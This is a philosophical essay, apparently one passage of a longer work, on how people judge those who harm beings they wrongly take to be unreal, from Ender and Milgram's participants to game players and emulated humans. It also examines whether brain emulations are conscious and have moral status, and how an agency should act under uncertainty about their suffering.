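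Milgram's participants made the opposite mistake. Those who believed the shocks were real thought they were hurting a man when they were hurting no one. Ender resembles someone who takes a live woman on a video link for an animation, while these participants roughly resemble someone who takes an animation for a live woman, since the screams they heard were recordings. The match isn't exact, because they were right that the learner was a real man who could feel a shock, though he received none.

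Someone who judges people only by what they believed they were doing should condemn the participants and acquit Ender, while someone who judges only by what actually happened should do the reverse.

### Poison taken for sugar

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put both kinds of mistake into short stories in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*. In one set, Grace stirs a white powder into someone's coffee. She believes it is either sugar or poison, and in each case she may be right or wrong. The table shows the four versions and where Ender and Milgram's participants belong.

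| | Somebody is hurt | Nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes she is doing harm | Grace serves poison and knows it | Grace serves sugar that she takes for poison. A Milgram participant who believes in the shocks presses the switch |
| The agent believes she is doing no harm | Grace serves poison that she takes for sugar. Ender destroys the buggers | Grace serves sugar and knows it |

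Participants tended to judge it wrong to serve sugar believing it was poison, but generally permissible to serve poison believing it was sugar. Belief therefore mattered much more than outcome, though outcome still had some effect. In a later essay, Young (2011) notes that people judge Grace more harshly when she accidentally poisons a co-worker than when she serves sugar, although her intention is the same in both cases.

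The tendency to judge people by what they believed rather than by what happened develops with age. Young children focus more on the outcome than on what the person intended. They start to judge accidents less harshly once they can take other people's beliefs into account (Tsoi, 2018).

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated an agent's beliefs from her desires and compared four kinds of moral judgement. Visitors to a website read stories such as one in which Jenny welds metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. In different versions, Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal, and she thinks the heat will reach the hand or thinks it won't. The metal then burns her partner, or her partner happens to let go in time.

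These choices give eight versions of the story, and Cushman wrote all eight for each of eight settings. Each participant read one story from each setting and saw each combination of belief, desire and outcome once. Four groups of 160 people gave ratings on seven-point scales. One group rated how wrong the behaviour was, another how much blame the agent deserved, a third whether the behaviour was permissible or forbidden, and the last how much punishment the agent deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

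| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These shares increase with the square of the difference between averages, so they exaggerate the gaps between factors. By a rough calculation, changing what Jenny believed moved the wrongness ratings about 4.5 times as far as changing what happened to the hand. The ratio was about 1.5 for blame and about 1.4 for punishment.

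The Milgram participants who believed the shocks were real expected to cause pain, though most did not want to, and they caused none. Ender killed billions in that battle without expecting or wanting to kill anyone. If people judged these cases as they judged Jenny, they would consider the participants' actions far more wrong than Ender's and blame the participants somewhat more. But the weight people give to an outcome probably depends on how bad it is, and the harm at issue in Jenny's case was a burned hand, not the death of a species.

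Cushman explains the pattern by proposing that people judge harm through two mental processes. In one, they start from a harmful outcome and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the action and consider what the agent had in mind. Judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. The 2007 study offers some support for this, since Cushman reports that its brain scans showed signs of mental conflict only when participants judged accidental harm, where the two processes lead to opposite judgments.

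Another experiment supports the theory more directly. This time Jenny's partner always ended up with a burn. In some versions Jenny caused it, and in others the partner let go of Jenny's metal and then burned herself on a different piece. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner and failed, people blamed her much less if the partner got burned anyway than if nobody got burned. According to Cushman, when someone is burned, people look for the cause, and they blame Jenny less when they find that she didn't cause it.

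This result is another reason not to treat blame as a measure of concern for the victim. The partner is worse off when her hand is burned, yet the woman who tried to burn her receives less blame in that case.

### Mistakes about what the victim is

Grace knows that her co-worker is human, and Jenny knows that her partner can feel heat. Any mistake they make is about whether they will do harm. No agent in these stories is wrong about whether her victim is human or can feel anything.

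Nobes (2023) describes a story that comes a little closer, because only the victim's identity changes. People thought a character called Garmess deserved more blame and punishment when the ending revealed that his victim, Drake, was an innocent family friend. But Drake is human whoever he turns out to be, so the comparison concerns his innocence.

The results for poison may not carry over to simulated humans. Someone who serves poison by mistake was trying to sweeten a drink, whereas someone who torments a conscious emulation, believing it is a game character, means to make it scream and is wrong only about whether anybody feels it. Observers who disapprove of playing this way would think worse of the player even if nobody got hurt, so they may excuse the player less readily than they excuse Grace.

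To test this, researchers could describe a player who hurts a figure on a screen, and vary separately whether she believes the figure is a live person and whether it is one. A second set of stories could vary whether she believes it can suffer. Each set would need a version in which the player causes the harm without cruelty, for example by deleting a file she thinks contains only scenery. Researchers should also ask participants whether anyone has been wronged, separately from how wrong the player's behaviour was and how much blame she deserves.

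### Objective and subjective wrongness

Philosophers distinguish between objective and subjective wrongness. An act is objectively wrong if it is wrong given all the facts, including facts that nobody knows. It is subjectively wrong if it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs were true. When Grace serves poison that she believes is sugar, her act is objectively but not subjectively wrong, and the reverse is true when she serves sugar that she believes is poison.

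Suppose a games company secretly copies someone's brain and puts the emulation into a game as a prisoner. Assume that the emulation is conscious and can suffer, an assumption the next section examines. A player, Nina, spends an evening tormenting the prisoner, believing it to be an ordinary scripted character.

Nina's act is objectively very wrong, because a being that can suffer is in agony for her amusement. Subjectively, it is no worse than doing the same to any other game character. Another player, Omar, believes a false rumour that the prisoner in a different game is a conscious emulation, and he torments the prisoner anyway. His act is subjectively terrible, even though the prisoner is a script that feels nothing.

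Subjective wrongness isn't the only kind that matters, even though people can act only on what they believe. Suppose Nina asks a friend at the company whether there is any problem with how she plays. If only subjective wrongness mattered, the friend could truthfully say no, because Nina believes the prisoner feels nothing. But the friend should tell her to stop. Nina wants to know whether she is really hurting someone, which she can't learn from her own beliefs.

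Subjective wrongness is more useful for deciding whom to blame, but it may not be enough, because a person can be responsible for a false belief.

### Kessel's case against Ender

Card judges acts almost entirely by their subjective wrongness. In the sequel, *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), Ender founds a movement whose only doctrine is that good and evil lie entirely in people's motives. The science fiction writer John Kessel (2004) attacks this view in his essay *Creating the Innocent Killer*, accusing Card of arranging the plot so that Ender can commit genocide and remain morally blameless. Salon (2013) similarly complains that, for Card, Ender's ignorance makes his choice more moral.

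Kessel points to Stryka, a student in the sequel, who objects that Ender's victims are no less dead because he didn't know they were "ramen", Card's word for aliens who count as human. Failing to recognize the victims as ramen is a different mistake from taking a real battle for a simulation. A commander could know the battle was real and still think he was destroying something like a nest of insects. Nina makes both mistakes, because she thinks that the scene is fiction and that nothing in it can suffer.

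Stryka is right that Ender's ignorance made no difference to the buggers, though he dismisses her opinion as a local fashion. One can agree with her without blaming him.

Kessel gives several reasons for blaming Ender, or at least the people around him. One is that Ender and his commanders were practising in order to destroy the real enemy, and the trick only made it happen sooner. This is a good reply to anyone who says that Ender had no part in the war, but it shows less about his guilt for that particular battle. A man who accidentally shoots his intended victim while practising for the murder has a murderous plan, but he did not carry it out on purpose. Most players who torment a game character have no plan to torment anybody real, so the argument doesn't apply to Nina unless she is practising to torment a real person.

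Kessel also thinks the accident is contrived, because people do not commit genocide by accident. That is a fair criticism of the novel as a guide to war, where commanders generally know that there are people on the other side. It would be less convincing for emulations, because a conscious prisoner and a scripted one could look the same on screen, and a player could make Nina's mistake without a contrived setup.

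Kessel's argument about the commanders is stronger. Card wrote in 1987 that the humans in the novel never imagined they were destroying a species and thought they were only removing its ability to make war. Kessel answers that the buggers fought as if they shared a single mind, and that decades earlier the destruction of one ship had disabled their whole fleet, so the officers should at least have suspected what killing the queen would do. In any case, the weapon destroyed the entire planet, and the officers knew how it worked.

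Kessel also objects that Card's view assumes good people always know their own motives. Ender does accuse himself of being a sadist like his brother Peter, but Kessel thinks these accusations only discourage readers from suspecting Ender of any motive except necessity. Real people can avoid a thought because they would have to change their behaviour if it were true. If Nina once wondered why the prisoner seemed so lifelike, but decided not to think about it because she was having fun, her belief that it was only a game is a much poorer excuse.

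In a 2009 postscript, Kessel says that intentions matter and that judging people only by results would be cruel, but he rejects the claim that only intentions matter. His view is close to that of the participants in Cushman's experiments, who gave intentions a good deal of weight but still blamed Jenny more when someone got hurt.

### When ignorance is culpable

In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), the philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance excuses people much more often than we tend to think. Suppose someone does wrong because she doesn't know an important fact. According to Rosen, we can blame her for the act only if we can blame her for not knowing, and we can blame her for not knowing only if she earlier failed to do something she ought to have done to find out. But she may have failed to do it because she didn't realise she ought to. Then we have to ask whether she was to blame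 for that ignorance too.

The questions end only if we reach a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that such a moment occurred, and so can seldom be confident that anyone deserves blame.

Suppose the company emailed every customer to say that the prisoner was a copy of a human brain, and Nina deleted the email unread. Rosen would excuse her if she thought it was advertising, but blame her if she saw the subject line, thought "I really ought to check this before I play again", and then played anyway, even though the prisoner's fate is the same in both cases.

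Many people will find Rosen's argument too lenient. Nina may have deleted the email because it never occurs to her to care whether she hurts anyone. Someone that indifferent has never knowingly done wrong, so Rosen's argument seems to imply that she is blameless because of the quality we would hold against her most. Critics could reply that we can blame people for not caring enough to notice, even if they never decided to stop noticing. Rosen could answer that nobody chooses to be indifferent either. The disagreement is then about whether people can deserve blame for traits they did not choose.

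Rosen applies the argument to moral ignorance as well as ignorance of fact. His best-known example is a slave owner in the ancient Near East, whose whole society took slavery for granted. The equivalent here is a player who accepts that the prisoner is in pain but sincerely believes that pain in a computer doesn't matter. If nobody had ever given him a reason to doubt this, Rosen would excuse him too. That is harder to accept than the excuse for Nina, because she would stop if she knew that the prisoner was suffering, while this player knows it and carries on.

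### Warning signs and the duty to inquire

A less demanding test is whether the person had reason to check and failed to. *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, a set of studies that also varied belief and outcome independently, includes a story in which Matilda sees a child about to dive into a swimming pool. A label on the side leads her to think this is the deep end, so she walks past without a word. It is the shallow end, and the child breaks his neck. The label gives Matilda a good reason for her false belief. If there had been no label and the water had looked shallow, she should have called out.

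Nina would have a similar excuse if the company had stated on the box that no character in the game was conscious and she had no reason to doubt it. The company would then deserve most of the blame, as Ender's commanders do. His teacher, Mazer Rackham, accepts this when he tells Ender, "We aimed you. We're responsible."

Screaming and begging are poor warning signs, because writers make ordinary game characters do both all the time. Nina should be more worried if the prisoner describes a childhood that appears nowhere in the game's story, names a real person who can be traced, or remembers what she did to him in a copy of the game that she has since deleted. None of this would prove that he is conscious, but it would give her a reason to pause the game and ask the company what he is, since she would lose very little by doing so compared with what he stands to lose.

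The company could tell Nina whether it had copied a brain, but not whether the copy feels pain, because scientists don't agree on a theory of consciousness. So she could do all the checking that anyone can reasonably expect and still be unsure. Her duty to inquire is then over, but she must still decide how to act when she knows that she might be hurting someone, which the next section discusses.

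The same test applies to Milgram's participants who doubted that the shocks were real. The screams were a much better warning sign for them than for Nina, because they had met the learner and knew that he was a man. A participant who was reasonably sure that the shocks were fake did nothing subjectively wrong by continuing. But one who merely suspected it could have refused to press the next switch until he had seen the learner. If he pressed it anyway, he risked hurting another man to avoid an awkward scene, and his doubt lowers his blame only a little. If he persuaded himself that the shocks were fake so that he could go on, he is partly to blame for his doubt.

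Ordinary people seem to apply something like this test. In *Investigating the neural and cognitive basis of moral luck*, Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010) found that participants blamed agents for accidents more because of their false beliefs than because of the bad outcomes. Participants thought false beliefs were less justified than true ones, and blamed the agents who held them more for that reason. Young and colleagues consider this a sensible basis for blame, because most of us think people should have good grounds for believing they won't cause harm.

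This defence has a problem. The paper opens with a father, Mitch, who leaves his small son beside a bath. Young and colleagues observe that we would blame him much less if the boy were still outside the tub when he came back. But Mitch has the same grounds for trusting his son in either case. If his belief looks less justified after an accident, the accident has changed our opinion of the same evidence. Kupfer and colleagues call this kind of reasoning, from an outcome to what someone must have been thinking, "backwards inference".

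People who learn that Nina's prisoner was conscious will therefore probably say she should have known, even if nothing in the game gave it away. A fairer way to judge would be to describe any warning signs, ask whether a reasonable player would have checked, and only then reveal that the prisoner was conscious.

### Whether the prisoner was wronged

Even if there were no warning signs and Nina's belief makes her completely blameless, the prisoner may still have been wronged.

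When Nina finds out what the prisoner is, she has to stop at once, and it would be strange if she felt no need to apologise or to help get him out of the game. She would feel this need much less if she had only read about the company's crime in the news. Someone might argue that an innocent accident harms its victim without wronging him, just as a man hurt by lightning has no complaint against the lightning. On this view, only the company wrongs the prisoner, and it uses Nina to do so, as Ender's commanders used him. That position is coherent, but the comparison with lightning leaves out what Nina may owe the prisoner, since nobody can owe a man anything on the lightning's behalf.

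The simplest explanation is that the prisoner had a claim against Nina that she not torment him, and she violated it without knowing. People violate claims innocently in everyday life too. Someone who takes the wrong suitcase from an airport carousel has done nothing blameworthy if the two look identical, but she still has another person's property and has to give it back. The prisoner can have such a claim only if he has moral status, and Nina's opinion of him doesn't affect whether he does.

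Those who say that only the company wronged the prisoner disagree with this account only about who wronged him. They still agree that he was wronged, and that Nina's belief that he was a game character did not make his treatment acceptable.

A false belief can't create a victim either. Omar may deserve far more blame than Nina, but there is nobody in his game to apologise to. Milgram's learner is a harder case because he was a real man, though he was part of the deception. If he had been an ordinary volunteer, he could reasonably have resented the teacher's willingness to hurt him, even after learning that the machine had never been connected.

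## The moral status of emulations and the case of simulated torture

The prisoner in Nina's game was wronged only if he had moral status, which the story established by stipulating that he could suffer. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) asks what would establish moral status for emulations in general. He imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how people react to torture, so it creates simulated humans with fully working simulated brains and tortures them inside the simulation.

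Chalmers thinks the experiment is horrific if the victims are conscious and suffer, but may be acceptable if they feel nothing. As in Nina's case, the staff's beliefs don't affect this.

The agency chose emulations because it expects them to react to torture as humans do. It therefore can't cite any difference in behaviour as evidence that they feel no pain. Their reactions wouldn't prove that they do feel pain, since a being might react the same way and feel nothing. Researchers who study pain in animals have a similar problem, because the more closely an animal resembles us, the more useful the experiment is and the harder it is to justify.

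### Zombies and Vulcans

To test whether consciousness is what matters morally, Chalmers imagines zombies, which is what philosophers call beings that lack consciousness but otherwise resemble us as closely as possible. A zombie holds conversations and screams when someone hurts it, but it has no subjective experience. Suppose that a runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless the driver switches it to another track, where it will kill five zombies. In Chalmers's polls, most people say the driver should switch.

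This suggests that consciousness matters a great deal, but not that nothing else does. To test the stronger claim that only consciousness matters, Chalmers asks whether one should save a single conscious chicken or a planet of zombies. Anyone who thinks that zombies count for nothing should save the chicken. People disagree about this case, and Chalmers is unsure. In his later paper, he says that in practice he would kill the chicken, even if he were certain that the zombies weren't conscious, because he might be wrong that consciousness is required for moral status. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, then a thousand zombies count for as much as one chicken, and a planet would hold far more than a thousand.

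People may also reject the stipulation, as many of Allen's participants did. Some who would spare the zombies may be unable to believe that a creature begging for its life feels nothing.

In his other case, Chalmers challenges the view, held by Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, that a being matters morally only if it can suffer or enjoy things. He describes a "philosophical Vulcan", a more extreme version of Mr Spock from *Star Trek*. A Vulcan sees, thinks and makes plans, and may want to advance science or help its family, but has no pleasure, pain or other good or bad feelings. Bentham's view implies that it would be fine to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, a conclusion Chalmers finds monstrous.

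Chalmers supports the intuition with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is odd that a being with only slightly less feeling than they have should not matter at all because it has none. If they matter less, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which Chalmers also finds monstrous. A defender of Bentham could reply that the capacity to feel is a threshold, because things can go well or badly for someone with faint feelings but not for a Vulcan, who has none.

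That reply isn't very convincing for a Vulcan who wants to go on living, because killing it would frustrate that wish. But then the killing may be wrong because of the wish, and not because of consciousness as such. Chalmers therefore describes a second Vulcan, who doesn't care whether it lives or dies, and says that killing it would still be monstrous. This judgement is harder to trust, because it is hard to imagine such a being without picturing Spock, who does care. Chalmers is less confident about simpler minds. The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else, and Chalmers is only somewhat inclined to think it has moral status. He tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being partial status, and that conscious thought gives it full status.

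If the agency's emulations suffer, Bentham and Chalmers would both condemn the torture. They would disagree if the agency removed an emulation's capacity for pleasure and pain, studied how it answered questions, and then deleted it. Chalmers would consider the deletion about as serious as killing a person, while Bentham would think it wronged nobody.

### The argument for equal status

An emulation has the same claim to moral status as we do only if it is conscious in the way we are. Chalmers argues that a perfect emulation would be, and his best-known argument for this imagines surgeons who replace a woman's brain one neuron at a time:

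1. The surgeons replace a single neuron with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. The rest of her brain works as before, so she behaves as before.
2. They continue until no neurons are left. She still behaves in the same way and says that she feels the same.
3. If she is no longer conscious, she lost consciousness either suddenly or gradually.
4. A sudden loss would mean that one neuron out of 86 billion made the difference between rich experience and none, which is hard to believe.
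5. A gradual loss would mean that halfway through she had only a dim trace of a toothache, yet sincerely insisted that it was as sharp as ever. Since she reasons as well as she always did, this is hard to believe too.
6. So she is probably still fully conscious, and a computer that runs the same processes would be conscious as well.

The fifth step assumes that people are reliable judges of their own experience, which they sometimes aren't. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But every part of the woman's brain still works. The first and last steps are more doubtful. The first assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does, and the last moves from chips in a skull to a program on an ordinary computer.

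Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, use gradual replacement to argue that a person would keep her rights if artificial parts replaced her brain piece by piece. They assume that each part contributes to her psychology, including her consciousness, exactly as the original did. An artificial leg doesn't change a person's moral status, and it would be strange if a small artificial brain part that changed nothing about her mind reduced it. If no single replacement reduces her status, neither does the whole series. People who already accept that she stays conscious therefore have no reason to deny her rights because of what her brain is made of.

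Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, wrote that "Substrate is morally irrelevant" unless it affects what a mind does or experiences, and compared favouring carbon to racism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, defend a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. The principle applies only if the experience is the same, so someone who accepts it can still doubt that an emulation feels anything.

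Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument is more general. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Some possible artificial beings would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve about as much consideration as we do.

Anyone who rejects the opening premise has to say that moral status can vary for no reason, so the disagreement is about which differences are relevant and whether every artificial being must have one. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social facts are directly relevant, so a body or brain matters only through its effects on what a being thinks and feels and on its relationships with others. They point out that this holds on the familiar secular theories, whether those emphasise reason, pleasure and pain, or social ties. A theist might say that God gives humans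 a higher status than psychologically identical machines, but Schwitzgebel and Garza suspect that a god who did so would be morally deficient.

They also consider whether an artificial being matters less because its owner can keep a backup. Copying may well affect how bad it is to destroy such a being. If a being splits into five nearly identical ones and one of them dies ten minutes later, less is lost than when a unique person dies. But backups don't excuse the intelligence agency's torture. Even if the agency restored every victim to a copy made before the torture, so that none of them remembered it, each would still have gone through the pain.

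Having created its victims also doesn't give the agency a right to hurt them, just as parents don't gain a right to hurt a child by bringing it into existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that we would probably owe artificial beings with humanlike minds more than we owe human strangers, partly because creators have special duties to what they create.

Chalmers concludes that, in a trolley case, it is wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He knows that this sounds unreasonable to someone who thinks of the five as computer processes, so he asks that person to suppose that we are in a simulation ourselves. It would then seem wrong for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them. This shows that if emulations are conscious, being in a simulation is a poor reason to count them for less. It doesn't show that they are conscious, because we take our own consciousness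 for granted when we imagine ourselves as the simulated people.

### Simulated storms and living bodies

The strongest objections are to the claim that an emulation would be conscious. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a mind would no more understand or feel anything than a simulation of a rainstorm would make us wet. He applied this to copies of the brain too, imagining a man who operates the valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection matches a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes give the right answers to questions in Chinese, but according to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

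Whether an emulation is conscious depends on whether consciousness is like rain, which a simulated storm doesn't produce, or like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. The comparison with rain illustrates Searle's view but gives little reason to accept it. His example of water pipes that simulate a Chinese speaker's brain is more persuasive, though perhaps only because plumbing doesn't look like something that could understand Chinese. A brain wouldn't look like it could either, if we didn't already know what it does.

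Searle accepted that something nonliving could be conscious. As Schwitzgebel and Garza note, he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand Chinese. But he thought it would need the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain physically produces consciousness, and that a program only describes those powers. So he could accept that the woman with chips for neurons is conscious, if the chips have the right powers, and still deny that a program running on an ordinary computer is.

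The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a more specific case for biology in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). On his account, the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive. It constantly predicts and adjusts variables such as heart rate and blood chemistry, and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. Seth also doubts that anyone can separate what a neuron does from what it is made of. A neuron has to keep itself alive as well as pass on signals, and its chemistry affects how it fires. If only another living cell could do all this, surgeons could not replace even one neuron with an artificial part.

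Supporters of emulation can answer that a digital human would have a simulated body, with a simulated heart to regulate. Seth replies that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. The question is then whether consciousness needs life itself or only the kind of control that living things happen to have. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, which is some evidence for Seth. But until people built aircraft, everything that flew under its own power was alive too, and flight turned out not to require life.

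Nobody can settle this at present, and Seth doesn't claim certainty. He thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. An accurate emulation of a human brain would be about as brainlike as a computer program could be.

Seth and Searle think that biology or causal powers matter because consciousness depends on them, so they don't reject the rule against discriminating by substrate. Someone who is indifferent to emulations for this reason may be mistaken about minds, but she isn't prejudiced against silicon.

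### Judging by behaviour

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher argues that we can avoid this dispute through what he calls ethical behaviourism. If a robot consistently behaves like a being that we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. He accepts that consciousness may be what makes a being matter, but argues that behaviour is our only evidence of it, even in other people. An emulation that pleads, plans and grieves as a human does would therefore qualify for the same moral status as a human, whatever hardware it runs on.

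An obvious reply is that we have evidence about each other besides behaviour. I know that other people have brains like mine and came about in the same way. Danaher thinks we trust evidence from brains only because it correlates with behaviour. But once scientists have learned which brain processes accompany pain, they can use that knowledge to correct what behaviour suggests. For example, a doctor may find signs of awareness in the brain scan of a patient who can't move.

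A recent simulation of a fly shows how misleading behaviour can be. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, apparently controlled by a simulated fly brain. Its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming were routines already programmed into the virtual body. The brain model only switched them on, and the body could have made almost any signal look like fly behaviour.

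Researchers at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a roundworm's 302 neurons to the virtual body of a fly, and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, so anyone who judged by the walk alone would have wrongly concluded that the model had a fly's brain. One of the paper's reviewers points out that the worm's neurons may have supplied a useful rhythm, so the result doesn't show that the wiring made no difference.

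Danaher could answer that walking is only a tiny part of what a fly does, and that his test requires similarity across the full range of behaviour. That is fair, and it makes the test harder to fool, so the language model trained on a diary would soon fail it. But the test works less well for a being that can't act. If the agency cut the connection between an emulation's brain and its voice and limbs, the emulation would show no behaviour, even though the processes that go with agony in a human brain would still be running.

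Systems that learn to imitate people are the most likely to behave like them without sharing their inner workings. A true emulation reproduces both by definition, so the agency can't defend itself by saying that the emulation merely imitates a person. It would have to argue, with Searle or Seth, that even the right inner workings are not enough for consciousness.

### Status from relationships

Danaher still treats moral status as something a being has and other people discover. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel question this. In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh argues that moral status arises from how people live with and respond to other beings. In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel says that we respond to someone's face before we know anything about what is going on inside them, and decide afterwards what kind of being they are. On such views, responses like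 the pity people felt for Nao the robot help to give it moral status, and are not just a possible sign that it matters.

This account describes everyday life reasonably well. Nobody tests a newborn for consciousness before picking it up. The account also explains why a family's dog seems to have claims on the family that a stray doesn't.

As an account of who has moral status, however, the relational view has trouble with victims whom nobody responds to. The agency's staff know its emulations only as numbered files, and nobody else knows they exist. If responses create moral status, these victims have none, and the agency could keep it that way by hiding them well enough. A relational philosopher could reply that status depends on the relationships people should have, and that the staff ought to respond to their victims. But the philosopher would then have to explain why the staff should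 respond to these files and not to a spreadsheet. The natural answer is that the files may be able to suffer, and whether they can does not depend on anyone's relationship with them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza give relationships a more modest role. They allow that being someone's parent, fellow citizen or creator may affect what one owes them. They also say it would be worrying if other people's opinions of a being's moral status helped to determine that status. On this view, a relationship can add to what the agency owes its victims, but the agency would still owe them something even if they were neglected.

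### Whether intuitions about emulations are evidence

Someone might hope to bypass these theories by asking what seems right. If most people feel that hurting an emulation is much less serious than hurting a human, perhaps they have noticed something that the arguments miss. The experiments on simulated humans give a reason for doubt, which philosophers would call a debunking argument:

1. A reaction is good evidence of moral status only if its causes have something to do with moral status.
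2. Reactions to simulated humans depend heavily on what people call the figure, how it looks and sounds, and what people gain by harming it.
3. For an emulation, these things have little to do with whether it is conscious or can suffer.
4. So reactions to emulations are poor evidence of their moral status.

The evidence for the second step varies in strength. Calling a woman in a photograph a "robot" greatly reduced how much mind people saw in her. Slater's virtual learner upset people more when they could see and hear her. The evidence on self-interest is weaker because the results of the study of robots in mines have other possible explanations.

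The third step needs more defence, because labels and faces are usually informative. So far, things with human faces have nearly always been able to suffer, and things called "robot" apparently never could. Relying on these signs is sensible in ordinary life. But they could mislead people about an emulation, which might have a human mind and no face, or about a game character, which can have a realistic face without a mind. People learned to rely on these signs among humans and simple machines, so the habit can't be trusted in these new cases. Self-interest, by contrast, was never a good guide, as the history of slavery shows.

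If the argument works, neither indifference to emulations nor sympathy for them is good evidence of whether they matter morally. People who feel little when they read about a tortured digital human may only be responding to the word "digital". Someone who is horrified by an emulation's screams would probably also be upset by a recording, and would feel less if the same emulation reported its pain as a row of numbers. The argument therefore leaves open whether emulations matter.

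Labels can produce sympathy as well as indifference. After researchers released a new map of the fruit fly's nervous system in September 2026, people used it to make virtual flies play video games and trade cryptocurrency. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that some people felt uneasy and one accused the makers of torturing the flies. Mineault replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't connect the fly's senses to its movements in a full loop. The accusation therefore seems to have depended more on the words "fly brain" than on anything in the programs.

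People can also correct such reactions. In *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, a forum user leaned towards giving moral weight to Eon's fly because he understood that the company had fully copied its brain. After reading how the company had built the fly, he wrote that he was much less confident. Evidence about the fly's inner workings is the right sort of reason to revise his view, but one person's post doesn't show how common such corrections are.

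The same doubts apply to philosophers' intuitions. The word "zombie" has unpleasant associations, and a Vulcan is easy to like because Spock is likeable. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that science fiction helps readers to see that bodies don't matter, but in films a human actor usually plays the robot, so viewers respond to a human face. One way to check a judgement is to change the details that shouldn't matter and see whether it stays the same. Chalmers does something like this when he asks us to imagine being the simulated people. Self-interest then favours the simulated people, but a judgement that stays the same from both positions is less likely to depend on self-interest.

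The argument doesn't apply to some moral beliefs, because they aren't reactions to emulations. People also hold these beliefs about humans and animals, for example that agony is bad for whoever feels it and that different treatment needs a reason. Such beliefs are enough to condemn the agency if its victims suffer, but intuitions are weak evidence about whether they do.

### Acting without knowing

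The agency can't wait for philosophers to agree before it decides whether to press the button. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have every mental property of the original, and treat it accordingly. A scientist would then need as good a reason to hurt an emulated mouse as to hurt a real one. Sandberg notes that this rule may be easier to follow than it sounds, because a researcher could in theory switch off the parts that process pain, which would act as a perfect painkiller. But the researcher would have to know which parts those are. The agency also couldn't use this method if it wants to study reactions to pain, so its experiment would count as torture under Sandberg's rule.

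The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a more flexible approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He thinks that if there is a realistic possibility, based on evidence rather than speculation, that a being is sentient, we have a duty to take precautions in proportion to the risk. He wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to decide what is proportionate. They would ask, for example, whether a precaution would reduce the risk enough and whether it goes further than it needs to. A panel might allow harmless tests on an emulated brain and forbid anything that would cause severe pain in the original.

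Another approach is to multiply. Suppose that an officer at the agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an emulation can suffer, and that the experiment involves 1,000 hours of apparent torment:

0.05 × 1,000 = 50 expected hours of torment

The emulation either suffers for 1,000 hours or feels nothing, and the 50 hours is an average that lets the officer compare this risk with others. If she would never approve 50 hours of torture for a human volunteer to get the same information, she shouldn't approve the experiment merely because she thinks the emulation probably feels nothing. If she followed the public's typical requirement of 67 per cent confidence before giving an AI any moral consideration, she could ignore even a 60 per cent chance that the emulation suffers, which amounts to 600 expected hours.

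If the agency runs 100 copies of the experiment, the expected total rises to 5,000 hours of torment. Unlike most risks, this one doesn't average out over many cases, because if one copy can suffer, presumably all of them can. There is still a 95 per cent chance that nobody suffers, and a 5 per cent chance of 100,000 hours of torment.

One objection to such sums is that the 5 per cent is a guess, since there are no past emulations to base it on. An equally thoughtful officer might say 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent, which changes the answer to 5 hours or 500. Large numbers make this worse. With a trillion hours of simulated experience, even a one-in-a-million chance of suffering gives a million expected hours, which could outweigh the certain suffering of many real people. Most of us would not abandon a hospital ward because of such a guess. Birch's approach avoids the problem by requiring evidence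 of a realistic possibility before any precautions are due, although people will disagree about what counts as realistic.

The sum also counts only the pain of torture. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be tortured may object to a 5 per cent chance of violating it, however useful the information. For that person, 50 hours understates what is wrong with the experiment.

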